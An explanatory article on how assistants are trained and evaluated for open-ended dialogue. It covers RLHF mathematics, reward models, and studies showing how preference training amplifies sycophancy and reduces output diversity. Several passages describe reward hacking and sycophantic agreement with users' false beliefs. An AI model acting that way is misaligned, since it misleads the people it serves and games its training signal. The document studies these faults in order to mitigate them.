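# Evaluating and steering open-ended dialogue in large language model assistants

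## What open-ended dialogue is and how assistants are trained for it

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the preceding text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer messages rather than continue them. People often give them open-ended prompts, which are requests with many acceptable answers and no single correct one, such as requests for a poem, a name for a café or advice about a move abroad. An open-ended dialogue is a conversation of several turns with no set goal, answer or end point, where a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the assistant.

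Open-ended requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify English requests from a public collection of chat logs. The model labelled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. This three-to-one ratio is a rough guide at best, because the sample excluded requests longer than 200 characters and conversations with more than one exchange.

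### Tasks a program can check, and tasks it cannot

Arithmetic is the plainest contrast to open-ended dialogue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train assistants, gives the example of a request for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the last number from the reply, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Code can be checked in much the same way. If the request is for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, a few tests run the function and compare its output with known values (the tenth is 55). Many different functions would pass, so a checkable task needs a test but not a unique solution.

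Lambert then presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from each of two assistants, and asks which is better. No test settles that question. This matters for training because developers can optimise a model against a reliable test for a long time, whereas a learned score of quality becomes unreliable sooner, as the model finds replies that raise the score without being better. This is called reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers still need learned scores for counselling and creative writing. The usual alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a second model applies to each reply, but it rewards only the qualities its writers thought to include.

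A single request can include some requirements that a program can check and others that it can't. If someone wants a wedding speech of under 400 words that mentions both grandmothers, a program can count the words and look for the names, but it can't check whether the speech would move the guests.

### A wedding speech

Suppose a man asks an assistant for help with a speech for his sister's wedding. He finds the first draft, at turn 2, stiff and asks for a warmer one, which he then finds too warm. At turn 9 he asks the assistant to cut a childhood story because his brother is in it, and at turn 11 he explains that his brother and sister have not spoken since their mother's house was sold. By turn 19 he has stopped discussing the speech and is asking whether he was right to take his sister's side and whether he should tell his brother to stay away.

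This conversation is long by human standards. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found that conversations in existing collections of human dialogue rarely ran past 20 turns. The dialogues they commissioned from professional scriptwriters average 11.29 turns. These have no right answer but keep an overall goal, such as making a pizza. The man's conversation also starts with an overall goal and no right answer, but it later loses the goal.

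Nobody can write down in advance what an assistant should say in open-ended dialogue, since two good replies, such as two speeches for the same bride, might have little in common. The older automatic measures, which come from translation and summarisation, score a text by its similarity to a reference, and similarity is a poor guide here even when a reference exists. In one example from Subasic and colleagues, a user asks how to check whether a printer is the default one. An annotator gave a model's reply 3 out of 5 for overlap with the scriptwriter's version and the lowest mark for similarity of style, but still judged it a reasonable thing to say next.

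A conversation can also go many different ways. If every turn had only three sensible continuations, twenty turns would allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different conversations. The assistant's replies and the user's messages also depend on each other. If an evaluator replaces the draft at turn 2 with a better one, the rest of the transcript no longer fits, because the man's complaint at turn 3 was about the old draft. The evaluator must either score single replies against a fixed history or produce a new conversation each time, with a person or a simulated user.

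The man also does not know at the start what he wants. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe this formally. They write the user's aims at turn t as a set I_t that grows as the conversation proceeds:

I_0 ⊆ I_1 ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

The user can state only aims that are already in the set. A more specific aim is added when the assistant asks about that exact aim or shows it in a draft. Asking "what tone would you like?" doesn't help a user who knows only that the draft felt wrong, but he may realize that he wants restraint after reading a draft that is far too sentimental. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that aims are never removed in this scheme, so it doesn't cover a user who drops the speech altogether.

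*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) covers that case by describing three kinds of change between turns. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may reveal a detail (it should be vegan), revise one (it should be in Brooklyn after all) or switch to another task, such as booking a table. The move from the speech to the quarrel is an unannounced switch. Assistants may handle it badly. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of tools for joint work between people and AI, reports that existing systems tend to reduce an uncertain request to one interpretation and act on it. An assistant that still treated the turn 1 request as the task would answer turn 19 with another draft.

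Finally, turn 20 affects what comes after it. "You did nothing wrong, and you owe your brother nothing" would probably please the man. But if it turns out that the sister hoped to see her brother at the wedding, the reply has done damage, and the assistant must spend the following turns defending it or taking it back. Scoring turn 20 by itself would capture only the man's pleasure. Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering the user where accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. It isn't clear whether the reassuring reply is sycophantic, because the assistant has heard only one side of the quarrel and the man may well be right. That uncertainty is part of what makes the reply hard to score.

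### From predicting text to answering people

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives more probability to each next token (a word or word fragment) based on the tokens before it. The resulting model simply continues the text it is given. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and then produces what looks like stray text from web pages. Given the man's request, such a model might well produce a forum thread in which other people ask for help with their speeches.

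The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example conversations, with special markers separating the user's messages from the assistant's. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the training loss excludes the user's words, so the model learns to write replies rather than requests. For conversations of several turns, some developers include every assistant reply in the loss and others only the last. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, on roughly 10,000 examples, while the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, on about a million. At this stage the model learns only by imitation, because each example contains one reply to each message and no information about which of two decent replies is better.

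Comparisons supply that information. Labellers read two replies to the same prompt and choose one, which most people find far easier than writing a good reply. The chosen reply is only the one the labeller preferred, and both may be poor. In Anthropic's early work, labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which reply they preferred. In conversations, labellers usually compare replies to the final message only. Where they compare replies at every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the one they chose, so the data contain few examples of how a conversation recovers after a reply the labeller disliked.

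The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r for any reply. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores a restrained draft of the speech 1.8 and a sentimental one 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77, so the model predicts that labellers will choose the restrained draft about 77 times in 100. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. Training minimises −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If a labeller picks the restrained draft, the loss is 0.26, and the update pushes the scores further apart. If the labeller picks the sentimental one, the loss is 1.46, and the update pulls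 the scores together more strongly than the other choice would have pushed them apart. The 0.77 could describe labellers who each choose the restrained draft about 77% of the time, or a group in which 77% always choose it and 23% never do.

In the last step the model writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The objective has two parts:

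maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here y is a reply to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_base is the base policy, the model before preference-based training (usually the fine-tuned model rather than the raw pretrained one). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π_base by averaging ln(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over the replies that π produces. A higher optimisation pressure β makes the penalty for that movement smaller. A reply that has become eight times as probable as before is penalised by ln 8 ≈ 2.1 points of reward at β = 1, and by about 0.5 at β = 4. Lambert, like much of the literature, uses β for the inverse quantity, so a larger value there means a larger penalty.

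Without the penalty, the model would move towards kinds of text that no labeller compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Lambert considers some over-optimisation unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. The objective has an exact optimum, which training approximates. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains on the labelled pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring each against its probability under the base policy.

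In the standard set-up, each prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model replies once, and the episode ends. The prompt may contain nineteen turns of history, so the reward model can take that history into account when it scores turn 20, but the user's response at turn 21 doesn't affect the score. Some developers treat a whole conversation as one long episode, but Kim and colleagues describe the usual methods as rewarding complete single replies, on the assumption that the first request contains every important detail.

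Current training recipes are longer than this one. Lambert reports that leading assistants go through many rounds of fine-tuning, preference training and training on tasks with checkable answers, and that their developers have not released full details. Outside researchers who find a fault in a commercial assistant can therefore rarely tell which stage caused it.

### Means of steering and kinds of evidence

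Developers and researchers have four main ways to change how an assistant converses:

- They can write a system prompt, instructions that precede the conversation, though the same instructions helped one small model and hindered another when Kim and colleagues tried to make them draw out users' aims.
- They can change the training data, for instance by adding conversations in the manner they want and removing stock phrases.
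- They can change the reward, with penalties for particular habits or a score for the conversation as a whole.
- They can alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, by adding or subtracting a pattern that goes with some trait.

Choosing among these requires knowing where a fault comes from. A flattering answer at turn 20 could stem from the labellers' choices, the pretraining text, the system prompt or the length of the conversation. Researchers can use mathematical models to derive what a perfect optimiser of the training objective would do, which can reveal faults that would appear even if nobody made a mistake. Human ratings show whether people agree about a draft. Automatic judges, programs that score replies in place of a person, make it practical to assess thousands of conversations, and comparing their scores with human ratings can expose their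 biases. Researchers can also send the same request for a wedding speech fifty times to see whether the assistant writes the same speech each time.

With simulated users, researchers can make controlled comparisons that real users don't allow, such as presenting the same request all at once or in pieces over ten turns. Measurements of activations may show an assistant moving away from its usual character before this is clear from its words. Records from deployed assistants show what real people asked and how they responded, but researchers usually can't rerun those conversations differently. Of these methods, only training experiments can change the suspected cause. For example, researchers can reward the whole conversation instead of the next reply, then check whether the assistant still tells the man he did nothing wrong.

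## Mathematical models of what preference training does

Preference-based training maximizes expected reward minus 1/β times the divergence from the base policy. This objective has a short closed-form solution, which researchers have used to work out when training makes an assistant more sycophantic or its replies more alike.

### The exponential-reweighting formula

Take one prompt x and treat the probability of each possible reply as a number that an optimiser may set freely, provided that the numbers add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines by attaching a multiplier λ to that condition:

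L = Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_base(y)) + λ (Σ π(y) − 1)

At the optimum the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − (1/β) [ln(π(y) / π_base(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π_base(y) + β r(y), plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Exponentiating both sides gives

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y to prompt x. As before, π_base is the base policy, r is the reward model's score and β is the optimisation pressure. Z(x) is the average of exp(β r(x, y)) over the base policy's replies to x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

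For any two replies Z(x) cancels, and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_base(A) / π_base(B)] · exp(β (r(A) − r(B)))

In the wedding speech example, the restrained draft scored 1.8 and the sentimental one 0.6. If the base policy writes the sentimental draft three times as often, training at β = 4 multiplies the odds of the restrained draft over the sentimental one by e^4.8, or about 122, and the trained model writes the restrained draft about 98% of the time. The labellers whose choices produced those scores would choose it only 77% of the time. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

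### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this formula to users who hold a false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.) They define A(x, y) as 1 if the reply endorses the user's belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem covers any behaviour g that an observer can score in a reply, including A:

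average of g after training − average of g before = Cov_base(g, exp(β r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over replies sampled from the base policy. It is positive when replies that show the behaviour tend to have large weights exp(β r). In principle, a developer can therefore estimate the direction of the change before training by sampling replies from the base policy and scoring them.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. At β = 4, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², about 7.39. The share of agreement rises to 0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7), or 76%. If correcting replies earn 0.5 more instead, the same training procedure multiplies the odds by e⁻², and agreement falls to about 5.5%.

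For weak pressure the theorem reduces to something simpler. The change in agreement is then approximately β · p(1 − p) · Δ, where p is the base rate of agreement and Δ is the mean reward gap:

Δ = average r of agreeing replies − average r of correcting replies

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy nearly always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification then effectively disappears. However, a low base rate protects less when optimization pressure is strong. With the same gap of 0.5, a base rate of 1% grows to 7% at β = 4 and to 60% at β = 10.

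Strong pressure can also reverse the direction of change, because exp(β r) gives more weight to the highest scores as β grows. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small construction. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while one in twenty correcting replies scores 3 and the rest score 0. Agreeing replies then score 0.85 higher on average. From a base rate of 30%, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2, where the corrections that score 3 receive most of the weight. Likewise, a few very high-scoring flattering replies could make a model sycophantic even though its reward model scores corrections higher on average.

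### From labellers' choices to the reward gap

Where would a gap in favour of agreement come from? Comparing two agreeing replies reveals nothing about it, and neither does comparing two corrections. Only mixed pairs, one reply of each kind, can raise one group's scores relative to the other's. Shapira and colleagues accordingly summarise the labellers' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds over mixed pairs:

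B(x) = average of ln[P(agreeing reply preferred) / P(correcting reply preferred)]

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labellers exactly and data are unlimited, B equals Δ. In the worked example, the gap of 0.5 then means that labellers pick the agreeing reply in 62% of mixed pairs. This fairly mild preference is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 76%.

B can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so weak training would reduce agreement. When labellers' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, for instance because their preferences form a cycle, B and Δ can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with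 four replies in which B is about 0.32 and Δ is about −0.07. They also prove that B still has the same sign as Δ if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

B concerns the user's own stance, so it can be positive both for a user who thinks a tax is too high and for one who thinks it is too low. Data that cover both sides of an issue equally can therefore still teach a reward model to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers may prefer agreeing replies because they feel more supportive, or because some labellers share the user's misconception. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters, reward models trained on ratings from people judging replies to their own prompts should be more sycophantic than those trained on ratings from independent labellers.

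Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much people favored agreeable replies in three sets of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged helpfulness as if the requests were their own. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which was built to study the values of people in five countries. In all three datasets, the most common outcome was a tie on agreement.

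Much of that lean is harmless, since it was often largest where the user was right. The results vary by dataset for invalid claims about morals and relationships, where agreement is a fault. For these claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, but it is weak support because the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and participants. The three figures are better evidence that B depends on how developers collect their comparisons.

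### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor replies that agree with the user. They took questions from factual test sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added either a user's guess or an objection to the assistant's first answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with a system prompt instructing the assistant to support the user's view and 64 with one instructing it to be accurate. They scored all 128 replies with reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

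Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so a larger one did not help within this range of sizes. On most prompts, corrective replies scored higher on average, and the theory predicts that weak optimisation would make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

They then applied pressure without training, using best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on how the replies rank, so the size of the reward gap has no effect. If every agreeing reply outranks every correcting one and the base rate of agreement is 30%, the best of four replies agrees with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, again 76%. In the experiment, sycophancy rose with N on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative one. They had measured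 the tilt on replies from a different model, so the result does more than restate the scores. But the same reward model did both the measuring and the selecting, so the test mainly shows that a tilt found in one model's replies carries over to another's.

A ready-made checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned starting point. This agrees with the paper's thesis but is harder to connect to the measured tilt, which favoured correction on most prompts. The two system prompts behind the 30–40% figure may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and reward models might prefer an encouraging tone whatever the content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the theory poorly. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

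### What the base policy contributes

The formula takes π_base as given, but π_base shows some deference before any labeller compares two replies. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, from the raw pretrained network to the released assistant. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far the log-odds moved towards B. In every pretrained model, the shift was already larger for more credible sources, with a professor's claim moving the log-odds more than an unreliable speaker's.

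By contrast, when the user answered a correct reply with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models largely kept their answer, while every later checkpoint dropped it more often than its pretrained ancestor. This could still be consistent with reweighting if β times the reward gap were large enough to make a rare behaviour common. But if supervised fine-tuning taught the model to back down, π_base would already include that behaviour when preference-based training began. Applying the formula to the finished assistant alone cannot show which of these happened.

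### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also ask how little a developer would have to change to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They consider all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. It is unique, and it is the optimum for a corrected reward:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y), on prompts with a false belief

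λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β r) over the base policy's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. In the first worked example, λ is exactly 0.5, and agreement falls from 76% back to 30%. In the example with superb corrections, λ is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2, where training already reduces agreement. The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing replies to a prompt by the same amount, so it preserves the relative probabilities within each group, including any preference for clear or polite replies.

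Computing a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. According to them, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a signal of this kind during best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their own penalty. Even if it worked perfectly, the penalty would only return agreement to the base rate, so the deference that Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models could remain.

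### How a majority taste takes over

The same formula applies when no reply is false and people simply want different things. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two replies, A and B, and raters of whom a share p prefers A. A reward model that fits them exactly has a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), and putting this gap into the rule about odds gives

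π(A) / π(B) = [π_base(A) / π_base(B)] · (p / (1 − p))^β

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the restrained speech and the base policy writes both kinds equally often. At β = 10, the odds that the trained policy writes a restrained speech are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so about 98% of its speeches are restrained. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use penalties of 0.01 to 0.1, which correspond to β values of 10 to 100. At β = 100, even a 51/49 split among raters produces about 98% restrained speeches. If raters also favour familiar wording, a tendency called typicality bias, they add reward to what the base policy already writes most.

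Whether this is a loss depends on why the raters disagreed. If the 40% misread the drafts, the training has usefully removed their errors. If they want a different kind of speech, they will almost never see it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF, where raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons, may be noise.

Pairwise comparisons also lose information about how strongly a rater prefers one option to another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which option A is always worth 1 to the rater. Option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the rater overlooks its value and scores it as 0. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, although B's average score is 4. At β = 10, an idealised assistant would offer A 98% of the time.

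Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which applies one weight to two terms. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over many replies, and the cross-entropy term rewards staying with replies that are likely under the base policy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, weights them separately, with a for entropy and c for cross-entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_base^(c/a) · exp(r/a), and ordinary training is the special case a = c = 1/β. If a = 1 and the base policy gives two replies equal probability, a 60/40 split among raters stays 60/40 in the trained policy.

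Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with direct preference optimisation and, separately, with Soft Preference Learning, then asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model trained with direct preference optimisation kept naming the doctor Amelia. Sampling with more randomness at each word gave more variety but also produced strings of non-words, while Soft Preference Learning varied the stories with much less damage to the text. It worked best at settings between ordinary training and full proportionality, because quality declined as variety increased further.

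### Preference collapse at low pressure

Lowering the pressure makes the trained model depend more on the base policy. Xiao, Li and colleagues study the case β = 1 in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). Suppose the base policy writes the sentimental speech 90% of the time, while raters prefer the restrained one by 60 to 40. The weights are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the trained model still writes the sentimental speech about 86% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the base policy gives one of two replies almost no probability, and training at this pressure leaves it there whatever the raters think.

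At β = 10, the same starting point gives about 14% sentimental speeches and 86% restrained ones. The two are equally common near β = 5.4. No single value of β reproduces raters' tastes across all prompts, because the value needed depends on where the base policy starts.

Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias. They then derive a penalty that would make the trained model match the reward model's preferences exactly. It is essentially −ln π(y|x), which averages to entropy over replies and doesn't depend on the base policy. With this penalty, the optimal policy is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all replies. They call this preference matching.

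Without the base policy, however, nothing keeps the model writing English. Almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and a reward model that was not trained on them won't reliably give them low scores. The small model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344 under pure matching, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and values in the thousands indicate gibberish. The practical version of the method applies the entropy term only to replies to which the base policy assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

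With that change, the mismatch between model and reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These numbers measure agreement with a learned reward, and nobody asked people whether the replies suited them better. In the Llama-2-7B run, the average reply grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The entropy that Xiao and colleagues recorded fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so closer matching did not make the text more varied by that measure.

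*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards one answer to maximising expected reward rather than to the KL penalty, which opposes that pressure. Xiao and colleagues' own starting example supports this, because without any penalty a 51/49 preference produces a model that always gives the majority's reply. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that diversity keeps declining without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it when the base model is capable.

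These accounts are compatible with the formula and differ mostly in their point of comparison. The penalty leaves more variety than pure reward maximisation would, but less than the spread of human preferences. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum gives some probability to every reply the base policy could have written, so total mode collapse can't occur in theory. However, a user will almost never see a reply whose probability is one in a million. Adding an entropy bonus doesn't always preserve variety in practice either. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work in which such a bonus failed once the policy had become confident in an inferior solution.

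### Is sycophancy built into preference data?

Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require another method. They classed sycophancy and mode collapse as tractable, though they noted that it was unclear how far RLHF caused sycophancy. The fundamental problems included raters whom a model can mislead, reward hacking, and the use of a single reward function for a diverse society. Later mathematics complicates this sorting, because in the two-outcome result a loss of variety follows directly from the single reward function.

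Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, goes further and claims that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. Cheng argues that the quality of a reply depends on the person, the occasion and many interacting qualities, but a comparison records only a choice between two texts. Agreement with the user is a simple surface feature that correlates with perceived quality, so it still shows up in these choices. Cheng proposes training mainly on prohibitions, such as rules against fabricated citations or false statements, because a rater can check each one separately and the list can become stable over time. This is a position paper without experiments, and Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions.

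The theory supports Cheng on the quantity of data. Shapira and colleagues already assume unlimited data, and the gap persists because more comparisons from the same labellers only estimate the same B more precisely. They describe sycophancy as a feature of the preferences and regard their results as an argument for supervision by written rules or other models. The claim that the fault lies in the structure of comparisons is much harder to defend, because training on comparisons reduces sycophancy if B is negative, and labellers in Community Alignment leaned slightly against agreement on invalid moral claims. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also cites Shapira and colleagues as showing that the direction of change depends on bias in the data.

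The agreement penalty is a second reply to Cheng, since it corrects the reward without new comparisons. It is also, in effect, Cheng's prohibition on endorsing false beliefs, so both approaches need a way to recognise an endorsement and a way to tell whether the belief is false.

Endorsement can be detected up to a point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items. But small errors can matter a great deal once a developer optimises against the detector. With the earlier base rate of 30% and gap of 0.5, if the detector misses 8% of agreeing replies, those replies are not penalised and keep their full advantage. At β = 4, agreement ends at 39% instead of 30%. At β = 10 it reaches 85%, and more than nine-tenths of the agreeing replies are of the kind the detector misses. A heavier penalty would barely lower the 85%. Shapira and colleagues themselves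 warn of this risk, particularly when a reply conveys its stance by selective framing.

In open-ended dialogue, it may be impossible to tell whether the user's belief is false. When the man asks at turn 19 whether he was right to take his sister's side, the covariance theorem still applies, because g can stand for telling him he did nothing wrong. If labellers prefer that reassurance, training will make it more common. But the penalty applies only to agreement with false beliefs, and neither the developer nor the assistant knows whether his belief is false. Penalising all agreement would also be wrong, since he may have behaved well.

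### What infinite data and exact optimisation leave out

With unlimited data, the reward model would have a separate, accurate score for every reply to every prompt. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and must generalise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains many users who are right, labellers will properly reward agreement with them, and a model may learn that agreement is good in general. The learned reward could then favour agreement on prompts with a false belief, even if B is zero or negative on every one of them.

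Reward models are likely to be least accurate on long conversations. Casper and colleagues note that developers with a fixed budget must balance the amount and quality of feedback against including long conversations. A reward model may therefore have been trained on very few 19-turn histories, and its scores for turn 20 will depend heavily on what it learned from shorter exchanges. Errors in those scores also create more opportunities for reward hacking.

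Exact optimisation means that training can set the probability of each reply to each prompt independently. In a neural network, however, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that makes the model warmer about wedding speeches may also change how it answers a medical question. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and it learns only from replies that the model produces. The formula gives a definite weight to an excellent correction that the base policy would write once in a million attempts, but that correction will probably never appear in training.

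The formula also describes a single round of training, whereas developers of leading assistants run many. If each round starts from the previous round's model and measures divergence from it, the exponents add. With a reward gap of 0.5, two rounds at β = 4 raise agreement from 30% to 76% and then to 96%, although the pressure in either round would look only moderate on its own.

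## Human ratings of open-ended replies

The calculations above start from the share of raters who prefer one reply to another. For open-ended replies, that share depends heavily on what researchers ask the raters and on how much the raters know about the user.

### Sensible and specific replies

Before preference-trained assistants existed, researchers mostly rated chatbots on whether they could keep up small talk. Google's chatbot Meena, for example, was trained on social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether each of Meena's replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is also specific.

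"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot", the paper that introduced Meena, asked raters whether replies were specific as well as sensible, because a bot can avoid mistakes by giving only vague replies. It demonstrated this with GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. They judged none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. The overall score is the average of the two percentages, which gave GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%. The best version of Meena scored 79%, and people talking to each other scored 86%.

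Even on these simple questions, raters agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. In pilot studies, Adiwardana and colleagues found that raters agreed less on more subjective questions. But narrow questions may not measure qualities that users value. XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot designed to keep users coming back, scored only 31%, although volunteers who talked to it said it showed empathy and personality.

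### Twenty-five opinions on each reply

Current assistants nearly always make sense, so raters now mostly judge which of several acceptable replies is better. Jiang and colleagues collected enough opinions to show how people disagree about this. They took 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, their collection of real open-ended requests. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of replies. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

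Many preference datasets have only about three labels per item. If the population is split 52 to 48 between two replies, three randomly chosen raters will all agree about a quarter of the time, and the question will look settled when it isn't. With 25 raters, unanimous agreement would almost never happen.

Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of raters who chose label k, and the result is in bits. Suppose 25 people compare the restrained wedding speech with the sentimental one and split 13 to 12:

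H = −(0.52 log₂ 0.52 + 0.48 log₂ 0.48) ≈ 0.999

This is almost the maximum of 1 bit for two labels. Now suppose one draft gets the bride's name wrong, and 24 of the 25 choose the other:

H = −(0.96 log₂ 0.96 + 0.04 log₂ 0.04) ≈ 0.242

On a five-point scale the maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, which occurs when five people choose each score.

Entropy tended to be high in the real comparisons. For some pairs, people's choices were spread almost evenly across the options, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. Ratings of single replies showed a similar trend. Replies that appealed to different people often had similar average ratings, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude they were interchangeable.

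Entropy ignores the order of the labels, so it can be high even when raters do not seriously disagree. Thirteen ratings of 4 and twelve of 5 have the same entropy, 0.999 bits, as thirteen ratings of 1 and twelve of 5. For comparisons between two replies, Jiang and colleagues also used a simpler index that counts a tie as half a vote for each side. If all 25 people call the two replies equally good, this index is 0.5, its maximum, although nobody disagrees.

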